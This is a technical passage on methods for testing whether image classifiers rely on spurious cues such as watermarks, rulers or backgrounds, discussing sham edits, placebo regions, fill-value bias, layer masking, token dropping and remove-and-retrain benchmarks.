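Some evidence suggests that Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand are otherwise well matched. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand pictures, in which the background is unrelated to the class. It scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so the comparison doesn't produce a gap by itself. But this network was trained on thousands of pasted pictures, so it might not be affected by a difference in seams that would affect a network trained on ordinary photographs.

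Results also depend on the replacement background. The most misleading insect backgrounds made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects, while most backgrounds did so far less often. A tester with only a few pictures should therefore try several backgrounds per object, in both the sham and the real edit.

### Replacing water with other water

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use a sham edit of this kind. One of their main datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. To remove the cue, they replace a water background with land, or the reverse. In the sham, they replace the background with a different one of the same kind.

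Waterbirds has an advantage over ImageNet-9 because its training images are themselves composites. Training on them exposes a classifier to the seams that a background swap leaves, so the classifier should lack much of the edit sensitivity that Mixed-Same has to correct for.

The researchers wanted to know how deep inside a network the effect of a cue can still be undone. They run the classifier once on the original picture x and once on the picture without the cue, x_A. At a chosen layer l, they take the original run and replace the values at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue. The rest of the network then computes a new score, s_l. They define

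W_l = (s(x) − s_l) / (s(x) − s(x_A)),

where s is the raw score for the class that the network originally predicted. A value near 1 means that the replacement at this layer has the same effect as removing the cue from the picture. A value near 0 means that it has almost no effect. In most pictures, W_l starts high and later falls and stays low, which Wang and Lu call "evidence lock-in".

They used three controls to check whether an arbitrary edit or location would produce the same pattern:

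- The sham edit uses the same pipeline and the same region but keeps the kind of background.
- The random regions lie outside the cue and contain exactly as many units of the layer as the cue's region. The researchers draw five for each combination of image, cue and layer, and average the results.
- The neighbouring region is a ring just outside a localised cue, again matched in size.

The sham edits and random regions did not reproduce the pattern, and the neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect. Wang and Lu show these results as curves but do not report numbers for the size of the differences. The work is new, and no other group has replicated it yet.

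The result for random regions is weaker evidence than it looks. The original picture and the picture without the cue are almost identical outside the cue, so the replacement barely changes the values in the earliest layers. W_l must therefore start near 0 for a random region and can't show the fall from a high value, whatever the network does later. The control also requires a region outside the cue of equal size, which doesn't exist when the background fills more than half of the picture, so the researchers leave such pairs out.

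The sham edit doesn't have this problem, since it changes the cue's own region. But the researchers kept only pictures in which removing the cue lowered the class score by at least 0.5, which could still make the real edit appear to have a larger effect than the sham. Suppose a classifier ignores the kind of background, but every swap moves its score up or down by 0.6, depending on the replacement picture. About half of the pictures would pass the filter, with an average fall of 0.6. Sham swaps on those same pictures would produce an average change of zero. The difference would look like shortcut reliance even though the classifier has none.

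Testers who want to use this sham to correct a prediction gap can avoid the problem by keeping all the pictures. If they need a filter, they can select pictures with one set of replacement backgrounds and measure the gap with another. Wang and Lu compared two ways of choosing the replacement, one that always took the opposite kind of background and one that ignored the class label. Across the 2,312 pairs that passed the filter both ways, the depth at which lock-in began had a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two methods. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on a particular replacement picture, but the real edit had still passed a filter that the sham had not.

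### Drawing the seams without moving the pieces

For some edits, no sham can run the full pipeline and keep the cue. Shuffling a picture's squares, for example, destroys the arrangement of its parts, which is the cue under test. The grid overlay in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* is a partial sham because it adds the seams but leaves the squares in place.

The table covers a ResNet-50 with basic training, the same architecture with a modern training recipe, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network. The scores appear to be relative to accuracy on unedited images, which would be 1. The share is the accuracy lost with lines alone divided by the accuracy lost after the full shuffle.

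| Network | Lines, 4×4 | Shuffle, 4×4 | Share | Lines, 8×8 | Shuffle, 8×8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic | 0.809 | 0.548 | 42% | 0.540 | 0.069 | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 0.870 | 0.837 | 80% | 0.554 | 0.344 | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.957 | 0.859 | 30% | 0.911 | 0.347 | 14% |

The researchers say the shuffle mainly disrupts local structure. This fits ConvNeXtV2 well but not the ResNet-50 with modern training, where the lines alone cause 80% and 68% as much loss as the full shuffle. On the 8×8 grid, these two networks score almost the same after a full shuffle, 0.347 and 0.344. A tester with only those two numbers would think the networks depend equally on the arrangement of the parts.

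The shares probably overstate the effect of the added edges. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, lines two pixels wide on an 8×8 grid replace about 12% of the pixels. They also interrupt real outlines, as the researchers point out, so the overlay destroys a little of the shape it is meant to keep. The two kinds of damage may also overlap, so the shares may not divide the loss exactly. Even so, the networks differ enough that testers should run the sham on each model rather than reuse another model's correction.

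### Reconstructing a picture without changing it

For edits made by software, the simplest sham repeats only the file handling. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tests AI models that grade image edits by adding cues, such as a watermark or a sticker, to the edited pictures. Its sham saves the picture as a high-quality JPEG and reopens it. This shows whether compression affects the grade, but a placebo patch is needed to show whether any added mark would.

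Generative editors need a more demanding sham. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, guided by a text or other description. To edit a photograph, the software works backwards to a noisy code from which the model can rebuild it, then runs the model with a changed description. Even if the tester only wants to remove a ruler, the model regenerates the whole picture and may alter fine texture anywhere in it.

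In a reconstruct-only control, the tester encodes the picture and decodes it with the same description. Write x_R for this reconstruction and x_E for the picture with the requested edit. The gap from reconstruction alone is

G_R = s(x_R) − s(x),

and subtracting it from the edit's gap leaves s(x_E) − s(x_R). If G_R is large, the classifier reacts to passing through the model even when the tester asks for no change.

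*PRISM* (2025), an editor for medical images, uses reconstructions to check that its edits are deliberate changes, not reconstruction errors. It reproduces the images well overall but has difficulty with small text. That would matter when testing whether a classifier relies on a hospital's label on an X-ray, because the reconstruction used as a control might blur the label. Subtracting the control's gap would then hide some of the shortcut reliance. Testers should therefore check that the suspected cue survives reconstruction before they use the control.

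A reconstruction can also be too good to serve as a control. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes two ways of finding the code for a picture. One retraces the model's steps backwards to a single noisy image, and the picture rebuilt from it may differ slightly from the original. The other also stores the exact noise needed at every step, so an unchanged description always returns the original. With the second method, G_R will be close to zero for any classifier. Because the stored noise was computed for the old description, unusual traces may appear only once the description changes, and the control can't detect them.

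A milder form of the same problem arises whenever the requested edit changes more pixels than the reconstruction does. Suppose a tester removes a ruler from a picture of a mole and the score for "malignant" falls by 0.20. Reconstruction alone changes the pixels very little and lowers the score by 0.02, which leaves 0.18 for the ruler. But removing a harmless hair of about the same size with the same editor lowers the score by 0.14, which leaves only 0.06 for the ruler. The reconstruction corrects for encoding and decoding but not for redrawing part of the skin.

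Stronger edits make this worse. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares its own editor with a baseline on changes such as adding a smile to a face. As the baseline came closer to flipping every prediction, its sFID, a measure of how far a set of pictures departs from real ones, rose above 24. Some of the smiles it added had glowing teeth. A reconstruction involves no intended change, so it can't reveal damage that appears only at high strength. Predictions that flip after an edit with such damage are weak evidence of shortcut reliance, even if the reconstruction gap is zero.

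A better sham edit makes a change of similar size to the real edit but keeps the cue. In the mole photo, the editor could replace the ruler with a different ruler in the same place, much as Wang and Lu replace water with other water. The tester can then compare how many pixels the sham and the real edit change, and by how much, both inside and outside the intended region. An instruction to preserve the picture, like the one in the earlier test of a model that answers questions about images, may produce too small a change to match the real edit because it doesn't require redrawing anything.

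Testers can also ask the editor to remove the ruler and then put it back. The final picture contains the cue but has the traces of two edits. If the score falls when the ruler disappears and recovers when it returns, a general reaction to the editor is unlikely to explain the drop. If the score stays low, the model may be reacting to the traces, or the new ruler may be a poor copy. Testers can then paste the original ruler's pixels over the new one. If the score recovers, the poor copy was probably the cause.

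## Removing an artifact without adding a new signal

A tester who removes a ruler from a mole photograph has to replace its pixels with others, because a convolutional network applies its filters across the whole image and can't skip missing pixels. The replacement is called the fill value. Common choices are black, the average colour of the training images, a random colour, noise, a blurred copy of the region, and content from a generative model.

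Testers often black out an artifact because black corresponds to zero, which seems to carry no information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) object in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that black is still an arbitrary choice if the network adds constants to its sums, because zero inputs then don't produce zero outputs.

Dabkowski and Gal, who gave the example of a green fill that suggests grass, wrote the edit in 2017 as

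E = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M),

where X is the picture, M is a mask with the value 1 where the picture stays and 0 where it goes, A is the picture that supplies the fill, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. No choice of A is empty. They were training a second network to draw masks, and it could have adapted to any single fill. They therefore used a heavily blurred copy of the picture half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half. Blur has a weakness of its own, since a blurred seashore still looks much like a seashore.

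### Predictions that follow the mask

Missingness bias is the shift in predictions caused by the fill itself rather than by the loss of what it covers. To measure it, Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the squares step by step. For a ResNet-50, they blacked the squares out. For a ViT-S, a small vision transformer that converts each square into a list of numbers called a token, they left out the tokens of the removed squares.

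When a random half of the image's squares were blacked out, many of the ResNet's predictions shifted to a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph half covered in black squares looks like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask. The transformer's predictions stayed spread about evenly over the classes.

The researchers then removed the least important squares first, using a heatmap from a ResNet-50 as a rough guide to importance. The ResNet still changed its answers quickly. Some of those squares may have mattered more than the heatmap indicated, but the transformer mostly kept its answers when the same squares were removed in the same order. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new answers were largely unrelated to its original ones, as measured with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.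 For a picture of a flatworm under one mask, the ResNet answered "cliff dwelling" and the transformer answered "sea slug".

This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. When the researchers blacked out squares for the transformer too, it showed much less bias than the ResNet but more than it did with dropped tokens. Part of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from its architecture.

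The crossword effect is probably smaller when a tester covers a single watermark. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that blacking out random squares hurt a ResNet-50's performance more than blacking out the most important squares first. They explain that important squares tend to lie together, while scattered ones form a maze. But the bias can also occur without a maze. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor" but labels "healthy" once irrelevant regions are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible.

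### When random regions do as well as important ones

Jain and colleagues also examined LIME, a method that hides many random combinations of squares and estimates from the results how much each square contributes to the network's prediction. A common way to check these rankings is to remove the top-ranked squares and count how many predictions change. They ran this check with four rankings: the network's own, one from a network with the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one.

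The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate under all four rankings. The transformer's predictions changed fastest under its own ranking and changed little under the random one.

The random ranking serves as a control. Without it, a tester would have seen many of the ResNet's predictions change and concluded that LIME had found the important squares. The tie has two possible causes. LIME's ranking for the ResNet may be poor, because LIME also uses a fill to hide squares. Or the ranking may be good, but the black squares disturb the network so much that the difference no longer shows. Jain and colleagues favour the second explanation.

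### A placebo for removal

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the ResNet and the transformer still found the same other objects. The ResNet changed its labels for those objects more often. Missingness bias could explain this, but the ResNet might also be using people as evidence for skateboards. Covering equally large regions without people would help to distinguish between these explanations.

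The same control works for a suspected artifact:

1. Draw a box around the artifact and outline the object.
2. Fill the box and record the change in the class score, G_A.
3. Move the box to a random place that overlaps neither the artifact nor the object, fill it in the same way and record the change, G_1.
4. Repeat this for K places, say 20, and compare G_A with the average and the range of the results.

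The placebo-adjusted gap is

D = G_A − (G_1 + … + G_K) / K.

In a removal test, shortcut reliance should make D negative. Suppose covering the source tag lowers the horse score by 0.35. If 20 boxes elsewhere lower it by 0.25 on average and by up to 0.40, the tag accounts for only about 0.10, and at least one meaningless box lowered the score more than the box over the tag. If instead they lower it by 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.06, the fill explains very little of the drop.

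The placebo boxes should also be in places where the fill changes the pixels about as much as it does over the artifact. Sridhar and colleagues point out that some squares in brain scans are already black. Blacking them out does nothing, so including them among the placebos makes the fill look harmless.

Some pictures have no room for a placebo box. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 11,221 of about 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, the box around the object covers more than 160 of the 196 squares. The tester can then fill the same area in pictures without the artifact, such as the same corner in horse photographs that have no tag. This also helps when the artifact always sits at an edge, where a network may react differently to any patch.

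A harsh fill can hide shortcut reliance even with a good placebo. If a black box anywhere takes the horse score from 0.90 to 0.02, covering the tag can't lower it much further, and D will be close to zero whether or not the model uses the tag. A small adjusted gap is therefore weak evidence against reliance when the placebo gap is very large. A smaller box or a milder fill lowers the score less, so any extra drop from covering the tag is easier to detect.

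### When the outline reveals the artifact

If a tester traces the letters of the source tag exactly and fills them with black, the lettering is still legible. A classifier that relies on the tag may then keep its prediction, so the removal gap will be close to zero despite that reliance. Covering a ruler with a black strip of the same shape causes the same problem.

Balasubramanian and Feizi studied this effect by covering the main object in ImageNet pictures with a mask that followed its outline. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour as the intact one, but not the object's shape. It also uncovers parts of the object, so a ResNet-50 should do better with it than with the intact mask. If the intact outline helps the network classify the image, this difference will be smaller.

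For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, the difference was much smaller with black or grey fill than with the method described next, which hides the outline better. The fill colour probably contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. A tester who blacked out the sunglasses and found that the network still gave the same label might conclude that it recognises sunglasses by the face around them.

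The fill colour can also lead a tester to underestimate how much the network can infer from the surroundings. With black fill, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, a related bird.

Placing the same outline elsewhere in the picture doesn't fully correct for the outline's effect. In the placebo picture, the real tag is still present, so a second, tag-shaped hole may add little to the horse score. In the removal picture, the hole may be the only remaining sign of the tag. Covering the whole artifact with a plain rectangle avoids this problem, as long as the artifact isn't a plain rectangle too. But the rectangle covers more of the surroundings, and Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a rectangle may suggest a class such as "crate".

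### Trying several fills

Repeating the test with several fills shows how much the result depends on the fill. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked squares under any two colours overlapped little more than randomly selected squares would. A result from only one colour may therefore be specific to that colour.

If the adjusted gap is −0.30 with a black fill, −0.12 with the mean colour and −0.26 with blur, the tester should report all three values. The direction is consistent, but the size is uncertain by more than a factor of two. Choosing the fill with the largest gap after seeing the results would exaggerate the model's reliance on the artifact.

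Fills that give the same result may still share a bias. Jain and colleagues found much the same drift whether the fill was the mean colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify objects in fully blurred pictures. A blurred watermark may likewise keep enough of the cue for the classifier to use, so a small gap under blur can mean that the removal failed.

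A more realistic fill has a similar weakness, because a generative model may restore what the tester removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a model that redraws a dog's snout because a snout is the most likely content there. One trained on Flickr's horse photographs might redraw the tag for the same reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a related method that averages the prediction over many plausible replacements. This avoids dependence on one fill but requires a model of which pixels are likely given the rest of the picture. If tags are likely beside horses, some replacements will contain tags.

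### Leaving the region out

With a vision transformer, the tester can remove an artifact without filling in the region, by deleting the tokens that cover it. This works because the model attaches a position code to each token and then processes the tokens as a set, which can have any size. The remaining tokens keep their position codes.

Dropping tokens removes the fill colour and the painted border, but the remaining position codes still indicate where the gap is, so a network could in principle respond to its shape. A transformer trained only on complete pictures has also never processed an incomplete set of tokens. Jain and colleagues found that training a transformer with half of the tokens missing barely changed how it reacted to dropped tokens, whereas similar retraining changed the ResNet a great deal. This suggests that incomplete sets disturb a transformer very little.

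Token dropping is also coarse. If a thin ruler crosses ten squares, the tester must drop all ten, including the skin around the ruler. The placebo should be ten dropped squares in the same arrangement. The method also can't test a convolutional network, whose shortcuts may differ from those of a transformer trained on the same pictures.

For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking. The network carries a record of the hidden cells from layer to layer. Before each layer, it extends the visible part a little way into the hole by averaging neighbouring values, so that the filters don't meet a sharp edge. If g is a layer with filters k cells wide, x its input and m the mask, with 1 for visible cells, the masked layer computes

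(x, m) → (g(Pad_k(x, m)), MaxPool_k(m)).

Pad_k fills in the cells along the edge, and MaxPool_k marks an output as visible if any of its inputs was visible. The final average counts only visible cells.

The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy as the researchers removed 16-by-16 squares. Each value is the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all fractions removed.

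| Method | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Grey does slightly better than black, but with both, oddly, removing random squares is worse than removing the most important ones. Layer masking gives the expected order, which is better evidence than its higher accuracy alone, because a method could keep accuracy high by failing to hide the content.

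Layer masking helps less with thin artifacts. The first filters of a ResNet-50 are 7 pixels wide, so if a tester masks only the strokes of a watermark and the strokes are narrower than that, every filter position includes some visible pixels. The network then marks every output as visible, and the method amounts to painting over the strokes with nearby colours. Masking a box around the whole watermark avoids this.

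Grey may be a reasonable fill for a network trained on pictures with random parts covered in grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way coped with grey fill about as well as with layer masking, or better. It still responded to the outline for classes such as sunglasses, so training with grey does not solve that problem.

### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues leave the picture and the network alone and correct the scores. Their method, MCal, takes the network's raw class scores z for a masked picture and computes

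R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, one per class. They fit both so that the corrected prediction for the masked picture matches the original prediction for the complete one. Because the bias grows with the masked area, they recommend a separate correction for each fraction removed. The method needs only the raw scores and no access to the network's interior.

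The measure of bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the network predicts each class on masked pictures and how often it does so on complete ones. If a network predicts "tumor" and "healthy" equally often on complete scans but 20% and 80% of the time on masked ones, the divergence is about 0.19. A network that guessed at random on masked pictures, but in the same proportions as on complete ones, would score zero, so a low value alone doesn't show that the predictions are good. But accuracy also improved at every masking rate, which makes random guessing an unlikely explanation. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. An earlier method, by Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), also corrects predictions on altered inputs, but it addresses misplaced confidence rather than the drift towards particular classes.

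MCal is designed for explanations, and in a shortcut test it could remove some of the shortcut's effect along with the bias. Suppose most horse pictures contain the tag and many of the masks cover it. A network that relies on the tag will lose confidence in "horse" on these pictures, and the correction will learn to restore that confidence. Fitting the correction on pictures without the artifact should prevent this, but Sridhar and colleagues did not test the method on networks with a known shortcut.

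A placebo already removes part of the bias that MCal corrects. Write z_A for the raw scores after removing the artifact and z_P for those after removing a placebo region of the same size. Then

R(z_A) − R(z_P) = W(z_A − z_P).

The constants in b cancel, so a fixed push towards "healthy" doesn't affect the adjusted gap in raw scores, with or without the correction. The weights in W can still change the size of the gap. MCal is therefore most useful when a picture has no room for a placebo, or when a tester counts changed answers, because a fixed push can move a score across the decision boundary.

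### Searching for artifacts by dropping tokens

Kang and colleagues use token dropping to look for artifacts that nobody has named in advance. They run a transformer on the complete picture, then 196 more times with a different token missing each time. The influence of token k is

Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_−k,

where ŷ is the probability of the correct class for the complete picture and ŷ_−k the probability without that token. One of their two indices divides the largest influence outside the object's bounding box by the largest influence inside it. A value above 1 means that the most influential square lies outside the box.

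In some ImageNet pictures with high values, the influential squares covered a watermark. In breast scans, some of them lay on fatty tissue outside the breast. The index also depended on how the model was trained. Three transformers of the same design all classified the same 26,317 pictures correctly. On those pictures, the index averaged 0.64 for one trained on labels and 0.35 for one trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures.

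A high value is a reason to look more closely, but does not by itself establish a shortcut. Among correctly classified pictures, the classes with the highest averages included ping-pong balls, hockey pucks and space bars, which are often tiny. For the transformer trained on labels, the average was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 squares and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the index detects reliance on context better when the object is small. But a box of 40 squares leaves 156 outside, and the largest of the 156 values outside tends to exceed the largest of the 40 inside even if influence is spread at random.

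The researchers had no pictures with confirmed shortcuts to check the indices against, so they compared the indices with a test that adds noise inside or outside the object. The two methods agreed on 59.5% to 79.5% of pictures, depending on the index and the transformer. These figures include pictures that neither method flagged.

Dropping one token at a time can also miss a large watermark. If either half of the watermark is enough for the classifier, removing one token of it doesn't change the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies this as a general limit of removing a single patch, which measures the patch's effect only while everything else is present. Once the search has located a watermark, a tester can drop all its tokens together and compare the effect with that of dropping groups of the same shape elsewhere in the background.

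## Retraining on edited images, and what that does and does not settle

A tester can also keep the same fill and train the classifier on edited pictures, so that they resemble its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to find out which heatmap methods identify the pixels that matter. They objected to the usual check, which deletes the top-ranked pixels without retraining, because accuracy may then fall either from lost information or because the pictures are unfamiliar to the classifier.

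### Remove and retrain

Their procedure, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary pictures, then use a heatmap method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each picture with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
3. Train five new networks of the same design from random starting values on the edited training pictures, and average their accuracy on the edited test pictures.
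4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Compare the results with those for a random ranking.

The random ranking serves as the placebo, and a good heatmap method should lower accuracy more than it does.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean pictures correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy was 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. New networks trained on pictures edited this way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed for the task, but the first network could not use it.

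However, the 63-point difference between the two results can't be attributed to edit sensitivity alone. The first network may have relied on fine textures, which scattered deletion destroys, while the new networks may have learned to use broad areas of colour, which survive it. The first network would then have lost evidence it relied on, even though the picture still contained other evidence for the same class.

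The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet for some of the rankings. Lower accuracy is better for a heatmap method. The Sobel filter ranks pixels by how close they are to an edge, without using the network.

| Ranking | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
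| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients rankings do worse than chance, although both seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues tested them without retraining. The last two methods combine 15 noisy heatmaps of the same picture and do far better than chance.

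### Why the worst ranking can look good

Hooker and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data in which they know the important features. Each example is a list of 16 numbers,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and its label is whether z is above zero. The values of z, η and ε are random and change from example to example, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four features contain any trace of z. The much stronger noise η runs through all 16.

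In one experiment, researchers fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would have if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone and informative features were being removed.

A smaller example shows why. Take three features, x₁ = z/10 + η, x₂ = η and x₃ = η, and a model that computes

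10x₁ − 5x₂ − 5x₃ = z.

This model is always right, because x₂ and x₃ cancel the noise in x₁. If a tester replaces x₃ with its average of zero, the model computes z + 5η, which has the right sign only about 56% of the time. A retrained model can compute 10x₁ − 10x₂, which is z again, so retraining shows that the task doesn't need x₃.

But the original model did use x₃. Its weight on that feature was −5, so changing the feature changes the model's output. The test without retraining correctly shows what this model depends on, even though it is misleading about which features carry information about the label. Someone checking a deployed classifier for a shortcut usually wants to know what the classifier depends on.

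### Replies to the charge that it is another model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmaps. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) make the same objection in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*. Jain and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from the retrained network might not hold for the original.

Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information is available elsewhere in the picture. They expect to detect such redundancy by deleting more and more pixels, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

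*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* also describes models for which ROAR fails. Suppose features A and D contain the same information and a simple decision rule uses only A. A correct ranking puts A first, but once A is removed, the retrained rule uses D and loses no accuracy. A random ranking that happens to remove both would look better. The paper recommends recomputing the ranking after each retraining for such rules, but describes this as unnecessary for deep networks, which can use all features at once.

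This defence works less well for shortcuts. An artifact is usually redundant, because the picture also shows the object. If a network retrained on images without the source tag does well, it may be recognising the horse, which the original network might have done only in part. Deleting more pixels doesn't help, since the horse itself carries the same information as the tag.

### Masks that reveal the class

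Retraining can also teach a network to predict the answer from where pixels were deleted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap method marks the object, so the deleted pixels are on the same side. The retrained network can then answer from their position. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a good heatmap method a bad score.

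To find out how much this matters with real pictures, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which record only the positions of the pixels a heatmap method would delete. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

They explain the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the class C, the mask M and the edited picture x′,

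I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the edited picture. If the fill is one flat colour, the mask is visible in the picture, so the third term is close to zero and the left side includes the full second term.

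Their alternative, ROAD (Remove And Debias), uses a fill that is harder to recognise. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together.

With this fill, the results became more consistent. Heatmap methods should rank similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels are deleted first. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two deletion orders was −0.01 with a flat fill and retraining, and 0.61 with the new fill.

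Retraining also changed the rankings much less. The correlation between rankings with and without it was 0.84 for one order of deletion and 0.94 for the other, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with the flat fill. Rong and colleagues therefore leave out the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one heatmap method from 65 minutes to about 33 seconds.

For a shortcut test, this is a reason to improve the fill and keep the deployed model. But the agreement is about how eight heatmap methods rank when averaged over many pictures, so the size of a single prediction gap could still be wrong. The fill also works best on scattered pixels. Inside a hole as large as a watermark, most neighbours are missing too, so averaging produces a smooth smear that a network could easily recognise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the method depends on properties of images and doesn't carry over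 to other kinds of data.

### Better scores with less information

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) use the data processing inequality to question what a good ROAR score proves. The inequality states that processing a signal, without further access to its source, can't add information about the source. If someone blurs a heatmap without consulting the network or the picture, the blurred heatmap can't contain more information about the network than the original did. If its ROAR score improves, the improvement must reflect something other than added information about the network.

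They prove that this can happen, using a picture of two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random. The label is the value of the first pixel. The heatmap points to the first or the second pixel depending on the model, so it contains information about the model. Deleting the indicated pixel removes the label's pixel only half of the time, and the best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. A fixed heatmap that always points to the first pixel contains no information about the model. But deleting that pixel always removes the label, so retrained accuracy falls to 50% and the fixed heatmap ranks higher under ROAR.

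Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps in two ways and ran both benchmarks on three sets of pictures. They made 81 comparisons for each benchmark and type of blur.

| Benchmark | Max-pooling gave a better score | Gaussian blur gave a better score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The counts measure how consistent the effect is but not how large it is, and some of the differences were small. The Grad-CAM heatmaps, which are coarse, were inconclusive.

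The likely cause is the shape of the deleted area. On CUB-200, a set of bird pictures, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy with half of the pixels deleted at random, but only 28.15% with a single random rectangle of the same size deleted. With 90% deleted, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. Scattered deletion leaves some pixels from every part of the bird, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

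Some of the advantage that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have over a random ranking in the ImageNet table may come from deleting compact areas. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels spread over the picture. Song and colleagues don't advise against ROAR, but they recommend reporting how scattered each heatmap is along with its score.

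Artifacts such as watermarks are usually compact, so a tester who retrains on images with the watermark removed should compare the result with retraining on images with a block of the same size removed elsewhere. Removing the same number of scattered pixels would be too weak a control and would make the watermark look more important than it is.

### Retraining without the artifact, or with it

Suppose a tester removes the source tag from all pictures, trains a new horse classifier and finds that it does as well as the old one. This shows that a classifier of this design can learn the task without the tag, but not that the deployed classifier doesn't use it. In the horse study, the Fisher vector model relied on the tag even though the deep network did the task without it.

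A drop in accuracy is more informative. If the retrained classifier does clearly worse than the original, and also worse than one retrained on images with an equally large block removed from elsewhere, the tag supplied information that the rest of the picture could not replace. The deployed classifier was trained on pictures with the tag, so it probably used that information. Retraining also shows developers how much accuracy they would lose by removing the tag from the training data.

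The mask can reveal the label during retraining too. If the tester fills the corner only in pictures that had a tag, almost every picture with a filled corner shows a horse. The new classifier can learn that a grey rectangle means "horse", and its accuracy stays the same because the rectangle has replaced the tag. Filling the same corner in every picture prevents this.

Retraining with the artifact has the opposite problem. A tester might paste tags into training pictures so that a pasted tag is no longer unusual. But the new classifier then learns whatever association the pasting creates. If a share a of the horse pictures has the tag and a share b of the others, and the tag is otherwise unrelated to what the pictures show, then seeing the tag should change the log-odds of "horse" by

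log(a / b).

The change is log 10, or about 2.3, when tags appear on 20% of the horses and 2% of the other pictures, and zero when the shares are equal. The tester sets the new classifier's reliance by choosing these shares, so a test of that classifier mostly recovers the tester's choice. These classifiers are useful as reference models for checking whether a test works, but they are not evidence about the deployed classifier.

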